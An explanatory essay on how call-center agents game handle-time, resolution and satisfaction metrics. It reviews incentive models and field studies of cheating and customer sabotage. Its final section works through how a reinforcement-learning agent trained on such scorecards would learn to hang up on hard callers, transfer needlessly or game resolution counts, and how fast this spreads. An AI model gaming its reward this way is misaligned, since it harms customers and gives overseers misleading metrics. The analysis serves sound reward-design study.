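where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of attention to speed and to solutions, and s is the attention that solutions lose for each unit that speed gains. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the agent's dislike of uncertain pay. Leaving risk aside, suppose B₁ is $10, B₂ is $30 and s is 0.2. The best rate is then $4, not $10. If s is 0.5, the best rate is −$5, so the center should pay agents to take longer. But s can also be negative. If learning the billing system makes an agent both faster and better at solving problems, rewarding speed is a better idea than it first seems.

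Adding a measure of solved problems may not stop the gaming, because the new metric may respond to other things. Callers call back less often when their problems are solved, but also when agents tell them to "give it ten days". *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on a measure that differs from the employer's real objective will not, in general, produce ideal incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How well such pay works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

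A teacher who drops essays to drill arithmetic is moving effort from one task to another, and adding a second metric can correct this if it measures writing accurately. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a different problem in a footnote. A teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her performance rating. A second metric wouldn't prevent this kind of cheating if she could get the answers for it too.

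### Which numbers each practice changes

The effect of a practice depends on the center's counting rules. The table below assumes that a repeat call within seven days counts against the last agent the customer spoke to, and that customers get an automatic survey about that agent after every call. It compares each practice with an honest attempt at the same problem. The rows on marking a case as solved and advising a caller to wait assume that the honest attempt would have failed. Agents want the first two numbers to be low and the other two to be high.

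| Practice | Average handle time | Transfer rate | Resolution rate | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging up on a caller | Lowers | No change | Lowers | Lowers |
| Transferring a caller he could have helped | Lowers | Raises | Raises if the problem is hard | Raises if the caller is angry |
| Marking an unsolved case as solved | Lowers | No change | Raises if agents' codes count | No change |
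| Telling a caller to wait past the repeat-contact window | Lowers | No change | Raises | Probably raises |
| Pleading for a top rating | Raises slightly | No change | No change | Raises if callers go along |
| Recording false contact details for an unhappy caller | No change | No change | No change | Raises |

When only handle time counts, the first four practices all help the agent. Adding a target for the transfer rate discourages only transfers. An agent who wants to get rid of a caller can still hang up or tell the caller to wait, and both become more attractive than a transfer.

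Adding a resolution target to a handle-time target means that hanging up on callers hurts an agent's score, because many of them phone back within the week. It also gives agents a second reason to close cases early, pass on hard problems and advise callers to wait. Adding a satisfaction target penalizes hanging up further, but it gives agents a reason to transfer angry callers, plead for good ratings and enter false contact details. Under the first two targets, pleading and entering false details only wasted time.

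Telling a caller to wait is the only practice in the table that can improve three of the numbers without worsening the fourth.

### One hard call under three scorecards

Suppose a customer has a billing problem that would take the agent 20 minutes to solve. On an invented scorecard, the agent loses 1 point for each minute on the call and 10 for a transfer. The agent earns 30 points if the customer doesn't call back within seven days and 20 if the customer gives the agent a top rating.

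If he solves the problem, she doesn't call back, and there is an 80% chance of a top rating. If he hangs up, there is a 20% chance that she stays away for the week and no chance of a top rating. If he tells her to wait ten days, there is an 80% chance that she stays away for the week and a 50% chance of a top rating, since she gets the survey while she still believes him. Pleading takes another minute and raises that 50% to 70%. If he transfers her, the points for resolution and satisfaction go to the next agent. His expected points are:

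| What the agent does | Time only | Time and resolution | All four metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem (20 minutes) | −20 | 10 | 26 |
| Hangs up at once | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Transfers her after 2 minutes | −2 | −2 | −12 |
| Tells her to wait (3 minutes) | −3 | 21 | 31 |
| Tells her to wait and pleads (4 minutes) | −4 | 20 | 34 |

When only handle time counts, hanging up is the best choice and solving the problem is by far the worst. When resolution also counts, solving the problem beats hanging up, but telling the caller to wait scores about twice as high as solving it. With all four metrics, hanging up and transferring are clearly bad choices. The best choice is to tell the caller to wait and then plead for a 10, and solving the problem scores within eight points of that.

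The center could put more weight on resolution. If the scorecard counted only time and resolution, solving the problem would score higher than telling the caller to wait once a resolved call was worth more than 85 points. But at that weight, an agent would also gain by spending 40 minutes on a problem he had only a 50% chance of solving.

If the center relied on agents' own codes to measure resolution, no weight on resolution would be high enough to make solving the problem score better. An agent who spends three minutes on the call and enters "resolved" gets the same resolution points as one who spends 20 minutes solving the problem, so the faster agent finishes 17 points ahead whatever the weight.

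### Whether faster agents solve fewer problems

How much harm a time target does depends partly on whether speed and resolution conflict. Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues (2012) used a year of records from a financial-services firm, covering 2.7 million calls, in *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers with Heterogeneous Servers*. They took the four most common types of call and the 228 agents who had handled at least 50 of each, and sorted the agents into 20 groups of similar performers. Across groups and call types, speed and the chance of resolving a call had a correlation of +0.41, meaning that faster service tended to go with more solved problems.

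Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that experienced agents are both faster and better, and that easy calls are both shorter and more likely to be resolved. Neither explanation means that an agent can speed up without solving fewer problems. A skilled agent who takes five minutes per call may solve more problems than a novice who takes eight, but fewer than he would have solved if he took six. The model's s concerns what happens when the same agent hurries, which can't be measured by comparing different agents. If agents entered the resolution status in the firm's records themselves, those who rushed and marked every call as solved would have raised the correlation between speed and resolution.

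Even a manager who cares only about speed should care about resolution, because unsolved problems come back as new calls. If every customer with an unsolved problem calls again and has the same chance of success each time,

agent time per solved problem = handle time ÷ chance of solving it

An agent who averages six minutes per call and solves 70% of problems uses 8.6 minutes per solved problem, while one who averages seven minutes and solves 90% uses 7.8. Mehrotra and colleagues simulated the firm's call center under different rules for assigning calls. When each call went to the fastest free agent, customers waited an average of about six seconds and agents resolved 85.3% of calls. Assigning calls by both speed and the agent's chance of resolving them cut the average wait to under four seconds and raised resolution to 86.6%.

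A center could score agents on handle time per solved problem instead of weighing handle time and resolution separately. Hanging up on a caller would then hurt an agent's score, because it adds a few seconds and no solution. Marking an unsolved case as solved would still improve the score.

Short calls may also reduce sales. *Human Resource Practices, Service Quality, and Economic Performance in Call Centers* reports that shorter handling times were associated with lower revenue. This is also a correlation, and agents who sell more may need longer calls.

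### A bonus for satisfaction

A bonus at a Dutch phone company is a more direct test of what happens when a center rewards one metric. In April 2011, the company introduced a quarterly bonus of up to 12% of wages for agents with high Net Promoter Scores. The bonus didn't depend on handle time. An automated system called back a random selection of customers who had agreed to take part, and agents didn't know which customers those were.

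Clemens and Sauermann (2023), in *Making the Right Call*, followed 388 agents from six months before the change to nine months after it. They compared agents who received the individual bonus with agents who never did, mostly because the latter were new, were on temporary contracts or had too few survey responses. The bonus had no detectable effect on average satisfaction, but it lengthened calls by about 25 seconds, from an average of 342 seconds. A center would need about 7% more agent time for the same number of calls.

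The effect differed between agents. Scores rose by about 11% among agents whose satisfaction scores before the change were above the median, after adjusting for things like tenure and department. Scores fell by about 14% among the rest, though the evidence for that drop is weak. Their calls also became 9% longer. Clemens and Sauermann think the bonus thresholds took too much effort for the weaker agents to reach. That would explain why their scores didn't rise, but not why they slowed down. Perhaps they tried to please callers and weren't good at it.

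The center didn't assign the individual bonus at random, and agents in the comparison group also had a new bonus, based on their department's average score. The study therefore measures what an individual bonus adds to a group one. The results partly fit the theory, because agents worked more slowly when the center rewarded something else. But the theory also predicts that agents will improve on what the center rewards, and only the stronger agents did.

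### Time with the caller and time after the call

Average handle time adds together parts of a call that agents can control to different degrees. In *Impact of Motivation and Workload on Service Time Components*, Ashkanani, Dunford and Mumford (2022) studied a US healthcare call center whose agents earned a fixed hourly wage. They combined two months of records on about 113,000 calls with a survey in which 64 of the 82 agents rated enjoyment and needing the money as reasons for working.

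When few calls were coming in, agents who scored high on enjoyment and low on money spent about 35% longer with each caller than agents with the opposite scores. When the center was busy, they cut back the extra time and the gap shrank to 5%. But the agents motivated by money spent longer on after-call work than those motivated by enjoyment, somewhat longer at quiet times and much longer at busy ones, when each extra minute kept more customers waiting.

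Ashkanani and colleagues explain that agents can use after-call work as a hidden rest. Managers track idle time, but they can't easily tell whether an agent who seems to be typing notes has already finished them. The hidden rest lowers the agent's recorded idle time but raises his handle time. If the center then adds a handle-time target, he may give up the rest, with no harm to customers, or keep it and rush the next caller. A center that tracks talk time and after-call work separately could see which he did. The study can't establish that motivation caused the differences between agents who work for the money and their colleagues, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

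### Whether a balanced scorecard ends gaming

In the invented example, a balanced scorecard removes the incentive to hang up or transfer callers needlessly. It still rewards telling callers to wait, because the center checks for repeat calls for only seven days. Suppose the center extends the window to 30 days, compares the reasons for calls, and finds that only 40% of the callers who were told to wait stay away that long. Telling the caller to wait and pleading for a good rating now earns 22 points, while solving her problem still earns 26, so the center has fixed the incentive by improving its check on an existing metric, without adding a fifth.

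Critics reply that agents will then switch to gaming whichever metric the center checks least. Some evidence from outside call centers supports this. Hong and colleagues ran an experiment with factory workers in China whose employer tracked only how much they produced. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret, and the inspectors found that it fell when workers got a bonus for quantity. Silverman and Perekoppi found that technicians at a home-services firm who were paid by the job worked faster than those paid by the hour and had similar defect rates, but did worse on customer satisfaction, the more subjective measure of quality.

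Rewarding one result doesn't always harm the others. In experiments by Al-Ubaydli and Andersen, paying people for quantity could raise both quantity and quality, because workers took the scheme as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring them. A new scorecard might have the same effect on agents who assume that somebody is listening to their calls, though the effect would presumably wear off if they found out that nobody was listening.

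All three studies concern how much care people took, not practices like closing cases early. To measure how far agents replace one form of gaming with another, researchers would have to track hang-ups, transfers, early closures and pleading in the same center before and after it added a metric. For example, transfers fell at the US bank that began deducting points for them, but that doesn't show what happened to the callers whom agents stopped transferring. Critics are probably right that some gaming moves, but they overstate the case when they say it only moves. A practice that still works under all four metrics usually takes more effort than hanging up, so some agents won't bother with it.

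Another approach is to leave agents uncertain about which metric will pay more. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an agent who knows which of two tasks is easier for him and concentrates on it. If he doesn't know which task will earn the higher reward, he has a reason to work at both. Suppose a call center tosses a coin at the end of the month to decide which of two metrics pays. An agent who puts all his effort into one metric gets either $200 or nothing, while one who splits his effort evenly gets $100 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will split it. But Ederer and colleagues point out that uncertain rewards also impose risk on the agent, and agents might reasonably resent a bonus that depends on a coin toss. The coin toss also wouldn't stop an agent from gaming both metrics, by telling callers to wait and then pleading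 for a 10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work differently instead, with the tasks that are easy to measure in one job with strong incentives, and the rest in another with weak ones. A call center could give password resets to a team with a bonus for speed, and disputed bills to a team on a fixed wage with no time target. An agent on the second team could spend 20 minutes on a hard call without losing anything. The first team would still have a reason to transfer any password reset that turned out to be complicated.

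## Why agents do it, and why many do not

Agents on the same scorecard can behave very differently. At the Israeli bank where agents hung up on callers to rest, one agent made nearly a quarter of the very short calls, while a colleague made hardly any. Both would have gained the same from a shorter average, so the metric can't explain the difference. The best evidence about what explains it comes from two experiments with telephone fundraisers and from surveys of agents who took revenge on rude callers.

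### Three accounts of cheating

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) compares three accounts of employee cheating. Economists usually assume a rational cheater, who cheats whenever he expects to gain more than he risks. Sociologists put more weight on conscience. An honest worker doesn't look for chances to cheat, because cheating conflicts with his idea of who he is. Psychologists point to weak impulse control, which leads a worker to take a small reward now even if he may lose his job for it later.

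A simplified version of their model covers all three. A salesman who can invent a sale does so if

(1 − m) × b > d × V + g

where m is the share of sales that the employer checks, b is the bonus for a sale, d is the added risk of dismissal, V is how much more the job is worth to him than his next best option, and g is the guilt he would feel, expressed in money.

Suppose a salesman earns a $2 bonus per sale and his employer checks 10% of sales. Inventing a sale adds 0.1 percentage points to his risk of losing a job worth $1,000 more to him than the alternative, and the guilt feels as bad to him as losing $1. He expects to gain $1.80 and lose $2, so he stays honest. If the checks stop, he gains $2 and loses only the $1 of guilt, so he starts to cheat. A colleague whose guilt feels as bad as losing $3 stays honest either way. A salesman with $1 of guilt who never thinks about the future ignores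 the risk of dismissal, so he cheats even with the checks. He would stop only if the employer checked more than half of his sales, because his expected bonus would then be less than $1.

The accounts therefore predict different responses when an employer monitors less. Rational cheaters should cheat more, starting with those who have the least to lose if they are fired. People with a strong conscience should carry on as before, or behave better if they had found the checks insulting. Impulsive workers should cheat more once they no longer face an immediate penalty, such as a deduction from this week's pay, but how much they need the job should make little difference.

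### A fundraising firm hides its audits

Nagin and colleagues tested these predictions at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to nonprofits. The callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company's computers couldn't match incoming donations to individual callers, so a caller could invent a pledge, much as a service agent can mark an unsolved case as solved. To prevent this, the company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors and deducted bad pledges from the callers' pay. Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted as few as possible.

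In June 1994 the company ran an experiment at four of its 16 sites. It raised the share of pledges it checked there from 10% to 25%, but told the callers and their supervisors about only some of the results, or none. Neither group knew that anything had changed. Nagin and colleagues call a bad pledge suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied having pledged or had only wanted information. They separately counted donors who had changed their minds.

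The table shows the suspicious pledges of 156 callers in the first two weeks. The callers could first notice missing deductions at the end of week 1.

| Site | Audit rate callers could see | Callers | Suspicious pledges, week 1 | Suspicious pledges, week 2 | Callers with more in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| C | 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
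| D | 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

At site D, where callers heard about no bad pledges, 16 of 39 callers had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. But so did 9 of 27 at site C, where the visible audit rate was still 10%, which suggests that part of the rise at site D was ordinary variation. Site D also had by far the most suspicious pledges in the first week, before its callers could have noticed anything. The number of its donors who changed their minds fell from 40 to 27, so the rise in suspicious pledges wasn't simply due to more donors changing their minds.

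The longer record, in which Nagin and colleagues compared each of the four sites with itself over more than a year, is more convincing. Callers reacted much more when the audits seemed to disappear than when they became rarer. In weeks that followed no visible audits, they made about 3 more suspicious pledges per 100 good ones than in weeks that followed a 25% audit rate, a large increase given that the average was only 2 per 100. With visible rates between 2% and 15%, the increase was less than 1 per 100.

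They also reacted quickly. For each suspicious pledge that a caller got away with in the first week, the researchers found about 1.3 more the next week. This figure probably overstates the effect, since someone who invents four pledges every week will have a high count in both weeks whatever he learns about audits. Nagin and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only differences in the audit rates that the company had set. Over the full 14 weeks, it came to 0.7 or 0.8 more suspicious pledges for each one that went unreported. That is still a large effect, and habitual cheating can't easily explain it.

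A caller could hardly have worked out from his own pay that nobody was checking, but talking to two other callers would have been enough. In a rough calculation by Nagin and colleagues, a caller who invents four pledges a week has a one-in-four chance of seeing no deductions even when the company audits 10% of pledges. The chance that three such callers all see none is under 2%.

Most callers cheated little or not at all. The typical caller had almost no suspicious pledges in a week, while the caller at the 95th percentile had about 3 to 10. This fits the conscience account but doesn't prove it. A caller who never invented pledges would seldom have had deductions, so he may not have realized that the audits had stopped. Some callers who didn't react may have been honest only because they thought someone was still checking.

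Callers' behavior varied with their opinion of the company. Just before the experiment, the researchers asked callers whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. For each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week, callers with below-average opinions of the company made 1.6 more the next week, while those with better opinions made 0.9 more. Resentment may make people feel less guilty about cheating. But callers who already cheated may have thought badly of the company because that made their cheating easier to justify. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied only the audits.

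The results were less consistent with the rational-cheater account's other prediction, that callers who thought they would struggle to find a similar job would be more careful because they had more to lose. Instead, these callers reacted more strongly, making 1.3 further suspicious pledges for each one that went unreported, against 0.7 among callers who expected to find a similar job easily. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some callers may have had poor job prospects because of the same lack of self-control that led them to cheat. They call this explanation highly speculative.

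### One evening of fundraising under different pay

Callers at all of the company's sites could earn a bonus by cheating, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without one. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) varied the pay instead. The researchers hired 81 people in Chicago to raise money for a charity by phone, each for a single shift of two and a half hours.

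Each caller got a list of 198 people and instructions to phone them in order. A third had given to the charity recently, and the rest were strangers from the telephone directory. Recent donors pledged on 7.1% of calls and strangers on 0.6%, so a caller who wanted to raise as much as possible had good reason to skip the strangers and pretend to have called them. After each shift, the researchers compared the marks on the list with the phone's record of the numbers dialed.

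One group earned $12 an hour. Another earned $8 an hour, plus $20 for anyone who raised more in pledges than a rival on the next shift. A third group competed for the same $20 but learned on arrival that their basic pay would be $16 an hour, more than they had expected from the advertisement.

Of the 16 callers on hourly pay, 8 skipped at least one stranger and recorded a false result. Under competitive pay, 15 of 16 did. With the surprise raise, 22 of 32 (69%) did.

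Competition clearly increased cheating, since chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 8 against 15. The evidence that the raise reduced it is weaker. Each person in a group of 16 accounts for six percentage points, and a drop as large as the one from 94% to 69% would occur about one time in 20 even if the raise had no effect. Flory and colleagues interpret the drop as gratitude toward the employer. Alternatively, $20 may have been less tempting to someone with a guaranteed $40 than to someone with $20.

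The callers on hourly pay earned nothing extra from false entries, yet half of them made at least one. Flory and colleagues suggest that these callers wanted to look good, or made honest mistakes. They may also have disliked phoning strangers who nearly always refused. A manager who assumed that nobody cheats without a bonus would have blamed the competition for twice as much misreporting as it caused.

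Callers also held back from some cheating that would have helped them. They knew that their rival would use the same list on the next shift. A caller who skipped a stranger could mark him as "no answer", which left the rival a call that would probably fail, or as "wrong number", which removed the stranger from the list. The first choice hurt the rival and took no more work, so a caller who cared only about winning should always have made it. But 69% of callers under competitive pay at least once used a mark that removed a stranger from the list, and 63% used one that left a stranger on it.

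An even better way to hurt a rival was to cross off past donors whom the caller hadn't had time to phone. This took no effort, and callers had no reason to think anyone would check. They did it in only 0.6% of 3,301 opportunities, and competitive pay made no measurable difference. As far as the researchers could tell, competition didn't lead callers to exaggerate their pledges either. This test was weak, because only a third of pledges turned into donations and even honest callers had many unfulfilled ones. Callers seem to have thought it acceptable to skip tedious work but wrong to ruin somebody else's chances.

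In both experiments, fundraisers made outbound calls to people they would probably never speak to again. Nagin and colleagues warn that conscience is less likely to restrain people under these conditions, while Flory and colleagues think that working for a charity may have made people more honest. A contact-center agent who takes incoming calls hears about the problem from the customer he would be cheating. That may stop him from closing her case early, unless she has just insulted him.

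### Getting back at rude callers

Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker (2008), in *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment*, surveyed 358 customer service representatives about unfair treatment by customers and what they did in return. Their questionnaire lists five acts of sabotage: hanging up on a customer, purposely disconnecting a call, leaving a customer on hold for a long time, deliberately transferring a customer to the wrong department, and claiming to have fixed a problem they hadn't. Representatives who reported more mistreatment also reported more sabotage, even after the researchers controlled for how fairly their employers treated them.

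*Daily customer mistreatment and employee sabotage against customers* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2011) used the same list with 131 employees who filled in a form every day. Business Psychology reports that they worked for a cell phone company in southern China. According to SupportIndustry's *Study: Call-Center Workers More Patient Than Callers* (2011), employees took about 75 calls a day and admitted to an average of about four acts of sabotage in ten days, or roughly one in every 190 calls. Customers mistreated them in some way in 20 to 25% of calls, so they retaliated about once for every 40 such calls.

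The employees who found it harder to control their emotions were more likely than the others to retaliate when customers mistreated them a lot, but not when the mistreatment was moderate. Mo Wang told HuffPost (2011) that the insults add up over a bad day until employees "just snap", so the customer who gets cut off may have been polite. This looks more like a failure of impulse control than a calculation about bonuses.

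Some of what the questionnaires count as sabotage may not be revenge. According to HuffPost, the employees mostly wanted to get rid of the complaint rather than ruin the customer's day. The questionnaires record what an agent did but not why, so one who hung up to protect his average handle time would tick the same box as one who hung up in anger. Four of the five acts would usually shorten a call, so only the long hold clearly points to spite or a wish for rest. Skarlicki and colleagues found that employees who reported more sabotage had lower performance ratings, so the sabotage doesn't seem to have helped them overall. But agents who are bad at the job may also make more customers angry.

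An agent's moral values can encourage revenge as well as prevent it. Skarlicki and colleagues measured how important being moral was to employees' sense of self, and how much they cared about showing others that they were moral. Mistreatment by customers was more strongly linked to sabotage among employees who cared about showing it, but this difference was smaller if being moral was also important to their sense of self. An agent who likes to be seen standing up for what is right may think a rude caller deserves to be cut off.

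All these figures depend on employees admitting to things that could get them fired. The forms in China were anonymous, but employees may still have left things out or forgotten them. Each employee also reported both the customer's rudeness and his own response, and an agent who has hung up on a customer has a reason to remember her as rude. That would make the link between the two look stronger than it is. At the Israeli bank, the hang-ups that stopped after management stepped in amounted to about 5% of calls, roughly ten times the rate employees in China admitted to for all five acts combined. The workplaces were different, but the Chinese rate of under 1% may still be too low.

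Song and Park (2022), in *The Relationship Between Employees’ Daily Customer Injustice and Customer-Directed Sabotage*, collected daily reports from 259 telemarketers at insurance call centers in South Korea. Employees reported more sabotage on days when customers had treated them worse. Reported sabotage was rare, averaging 1.18 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (more than seven times a day). About 72% of the variation was between employees, and the rest was between days for the same employee. If the reports are accurate, a few people commit most of the sabotage, as at the bank. Song and Park recommend checking such reports against recorded conversations, which a call center can do more easily than most workplaces.

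### Unfair treatment by employers

An agent who resents his employer may take it out on customers. *Bad bosses inspire employees to sabotage customers* (2015), from the University of British Columbia, describes a survey of 579 call-center employees in North America and South Korea. Those who placed little importance on their moral identity were more likely to sabotage rude customers if they thought their supervisor treated them unjustly.

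A stronger test is what happens when an employer does something that employees resent. In *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020) studied a US sales call center that reduced pay by raising two sales targets. Some employees left. Others had unusually many customers ask for refunds, which cost both the employees and the company money. The company believed these employees were deliberately selling customers the wrong items, and the paper presents evidence that they were. The 2022 version adds that longer-serving employees retaliated without leaving, while newer ones reacted more strongly, both retaliating and leaving.

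An employee who sells the wrong item on purpose gives up money to hurt the company, because the refund lowers his own earnings. The customer also has to return something she didn't want. This isn't gaming the metric, and a manager who looked only for practices that raise an agent's score wouldn't think to check for it.

Employees may also resent how a company treats their colleagues. *Measuring the Indirect effects of adverse employer behavior on worker productivity* reports an experiment in which a call center hired people for two shifts and laid some of them off after the first. The remaining workers' productivity fell by 12%, and the researchers think this was most likely because the workers considered the layoffs unfair.

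A pay cut doesn't always have this effect. *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes* studies an inbound sales call center where a new pay scheme reduced take-home pay by 7% for the average affected worker. More of the most productive employees left, but those who stayed performed about as well as before. One difference may be how workers saw the change, since moving a target just as they learn to reach it can look like a trick.

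### Tiredness, fear and an agreed pace

Many agents cut corners because they are tired. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), a report for the Communications Workers of America union, notes that call centers are known for electronic monitoring and tightly controlled schedules. An agent who can't leave his desk for five minutes can rest only during a call or just after one, even if that raises his handle time.

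Strain also makes agents less patient. In a survey of 107 contact-center representatives, *The effects of interpersonal customer mistreatment on employee retaliation* found a stronger link between mistreatment by customers and retaliation against them among representatives under more psychological strain. Giving agents a break after an abusive call might therefore prevent some hang-ups that changing the scorecard would not.

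Fear of dismissal stops some agents from gaming their targets. It can also affect which method they choose. An agent can be fired for hanging up on customers but probably not for telling them to wait ten days, so a frightened agent has reason to choose the delay, which is harder to prove. But fear can also cause gaming. An agent whose low scores put his job at risk may decide that he has nothing to lose by closing cases early. Agents also don't always weigh these risks accurately. The players in the transfer experiment overreacted to a penalty of about a cent, and a real warning letter would presumably worry people more.

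Anger can also override fear of punishment. Utah State University's *USU Huntsman Research Explores Why Employees Sabotage Hostile Customers* says that employees retaliate even though they know it could cost them their jobs. One of the researchers told Kellogg Insight that these decisions are "very quick and implicit". If so, threatening harsher punishment may do little to deter agents, because they aren't thinking about punishment at the time. In a survey of 135 call-center workers and an experiment, the researchers found that people who believed their workplace was highly ethical were less likely to retaliate, even when they had come to look down on the customer.

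Agents can also resist a target together. Ethnographers who spent long periods in factories have described crews that settled on a pace and put pressure on anyone who beat it. Agents could have the same reason to do this. Suppose a team averages 420 seconds per call and one member gets down to 360 by working harder. If the manager then sets 360 as the target for everyone, the whole team, including him, has to work harder for the same bonus. The others may persuade him to slow down before the manager notices. The call center that cut pay by raising its targets shows that fear of a harder target can be reasonable. An agreed pace would be hard to detect, because the team's handle times would look ordinary.

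### What motives add and what they hold back

People's motives lead them to do things that no metric rewards. The agent who leaves a rude caller on hold raises his own average handle time, and the salesman who sells the wrong item loses money on the refund. Half of the fundraisers on hourly pay lied about calls when nothing depended on it. Removing a target would stop none of this and would in some cases make it easier, since an agent without a handle-time target could keep a rude caller on hold for as long as he liked.

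Motives also keep people from doing some things that a metric rewards. Most of the fundraisers at the site without visible audits didn't start inventing more pledges, and almost none of the callers in Chicago crossed off donors to beat a rival. On the hypothetical scorecard in the previous section, an agent earned the most points by telling a customer to wait ten days and then pleading for a top rating. Many agents would presumably refuse to do that to somebody who trusted them, even if they knew it would earn the most points.

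A center with little gaming may therefore have a bad scorecard and decent staff. Its managers might not notice the scorecard's flaws until the staff change or the company gives agents a reason to resent it. If 10 of 100 agents are willing to close cases early and a badly handled pay cut raises that to 30, the number doing it triples even though the scorecard hasn't changed. To know how much gaming a scorecard encourages, a manager has to work out which practices it rewards, as well as count how many agents currently use them.

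## What the same metrics would teach a learning agent

Suppose a company gives some of its calls to a learning agent and trains it on the scorecard it used for its human agents. The learning agent doesn't get tired or hold grudges, and it can't lose its job over a bad month. It also has no guilt to keep it from misleading a trusting customer, unless its training has given it something that works like guilt. The practices it picks up therefore depend mostly on the reward and the details of the training.

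*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of reward training, points out that a model can learn actions that earn a high reward without ever representing the idea of reward. In the extreme case, it memorizes a table of good actions. A learning agent could hang up on thousands of callers in this way without wanting shorter calls or a high score.

### What has to hold before training finds a practice

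Training will find a practice and spread it if all of these conditions hold:

- The reward, as the software computes it, is higher for the practice than for honest work.
- The learning agent is able to carry out the practice.
- It tries the practice now and then, by chance or because it already knows it.
- The training software credits the gain to the conversation that produced it.
- No penalty outweighs the gain.

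The first condition depends only on the formula, not on what its designers intended. Salesforce counts a conversation with its customer-service software as resolved when it ends without a handoff to a human, though it separately tracks customers who confirm that the software solved their problem. Outlearn quotes a similar rule from the software company Intercom, which assumes a resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help and reverses it if the customer comes back. If either count were used as the reward, a learning agent would receive the same reward for a customer who left in disgust and never returned as for a satisfied one.

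A learning agent's options depend on its tools. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a company's referral program. Its seven tools only look things up, so it can't enter a false resolution code or pay a customer for a good rating. It can still hand a customer to a human when it could have helped her itself.

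Training can only strengthen practices that the learning agent tries, however well others would score. In a common method called GRPO, the software samples several responses to the same conversation and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the learning agent hangs up 1% of the time and each group has eight responses, 92% of groups contain no hang-up. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1, the agent learns nothing from a group whose responses all succeed or all fail, because they all score the same.

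Which actions get credit for an outcome depends on where an episode ends. If each call is its own episode, a customer who phones back angry after a hang-up lowers the reward for the second call but not the first. Similarly, telling a caller to wait ten days earns nothing extra on the day, so training can reward it only if the software goes back a week later and labels the call as having no repeat.

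### The price at which hanging up wins

Suppose the reward is 1 for a solved case, minus b for each minute of the call:

expected reward = chance of solving the case − b × minutes

An honest call takes 8 minutes and solves the problem 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 − 8b on average. A hang-up takes 0.1 minutes and solves nothing, so it earns −0.1b. Hanging up is better when

b > 0.7 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.089

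If the designers value a solved case at $10, this threshold is 89 cents a minute, or $53 an hour. That is much more than a human agent's wage of $20 an hour, and presumably more than the cost of running a learning agent. Designers who penalized time at its real cost would stay well below the threshold, but copying a scorecard that weights speed heavily could push them over it.

The threshold applies to the average call, and a policy can treat callers differently. At b = 0.05, an honest call still earns 0.3 on average. But if the learning agent has only a 30% chance of solving a caller's problem in eight minutes, helping her earns 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1, and hanging up is better. The learning agent would help most callers and hang up on those with hard problems, and its averages would still look good.

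Treating a customer's repeat calls as part of the same episode does very little by itself. Suppose 80% of customers with an unsolved problem call back each time. A learning agent that always tries to help solves 92% of cases and spends 10.5 minutes on each. One that always hangs up takes five calls per customer, totaling half a minute, before the customer gives up. The threshold rises only from 0.089 to 0.092. Deducting 1 point for each call that ends without a solution works better, doubling the threshold for a single call to 0.177.

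*Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that routes calls to staff and loses 1 point for each second a caller waits and 125 points for each caller who abandons the queue. If the system could make callers abandon the queue, it would score higher by doing so with any caller likely to wait more than 125 seconds.

The formula for a speed reward matters as well as its size. *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025) examines a reward of 1 ÷ (1 + time taken) for each finished case. Two cases that take 1 and 10 units of time earn 0.59 together, while two that take 5 each earn only 0.33, even though their average time is shorter. A learning agent with this reward could earn more by rushing an easy case and leaving a hard one waiting.

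### Why hang-ups spread slowly at first

Let p be the probability that the learning agent hangs up. Training software usually adjusts it through the log-odds, z = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). In the two-action case that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze, each update changes z on average by

change in z = η × p × (1 − p) × gap

where η is the learning rate and the gap is the average reward for hanging up minus the average reward for an honest call. Since p itself moves by about p × (1 − p) for each unit of z,

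change in p ≈ η × [p × (1 − p)]² × gap

When b = 0.1, just above the threshold, an honest call earns −0.1 and a hang-up −0.01, a gap of 0.09. With η = 1 and hang-ups at 1%, one update raises them to 1.0009%. At 50%, one update adds 0.56 percentage points, more than 600 times as much. The update is smaller when hang-ups are rare because the software has few chances to compare them with honest calls, and because a given change in the log-odds moves a small probability very little.

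Hang-ups take about 570 updates to go from 1% to 2% of calls, another 480 to reach 10%, and then only 150 more to reach half. A designer who checked after 500 updates would find them at 1.8% and might put the rise down to chance. (GRPO first divides rewards by their spread within each group, which changes these speeds and shifts the threshold somewhat.)

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, uses a similar equation, borrowed from population genetics, to forecast which behaviors training will amplify. The inputs are how common a behavior is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The company measures both from a few dozen scored groups before training begins. A contact center could forecast hang-ups the same way instead of waiting for them to show up in the call records.

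### Judging each practice

In the table, each conversation is one episode, and the reward combines a penalty per minute, a resolution measure and the score from an automatic survey.

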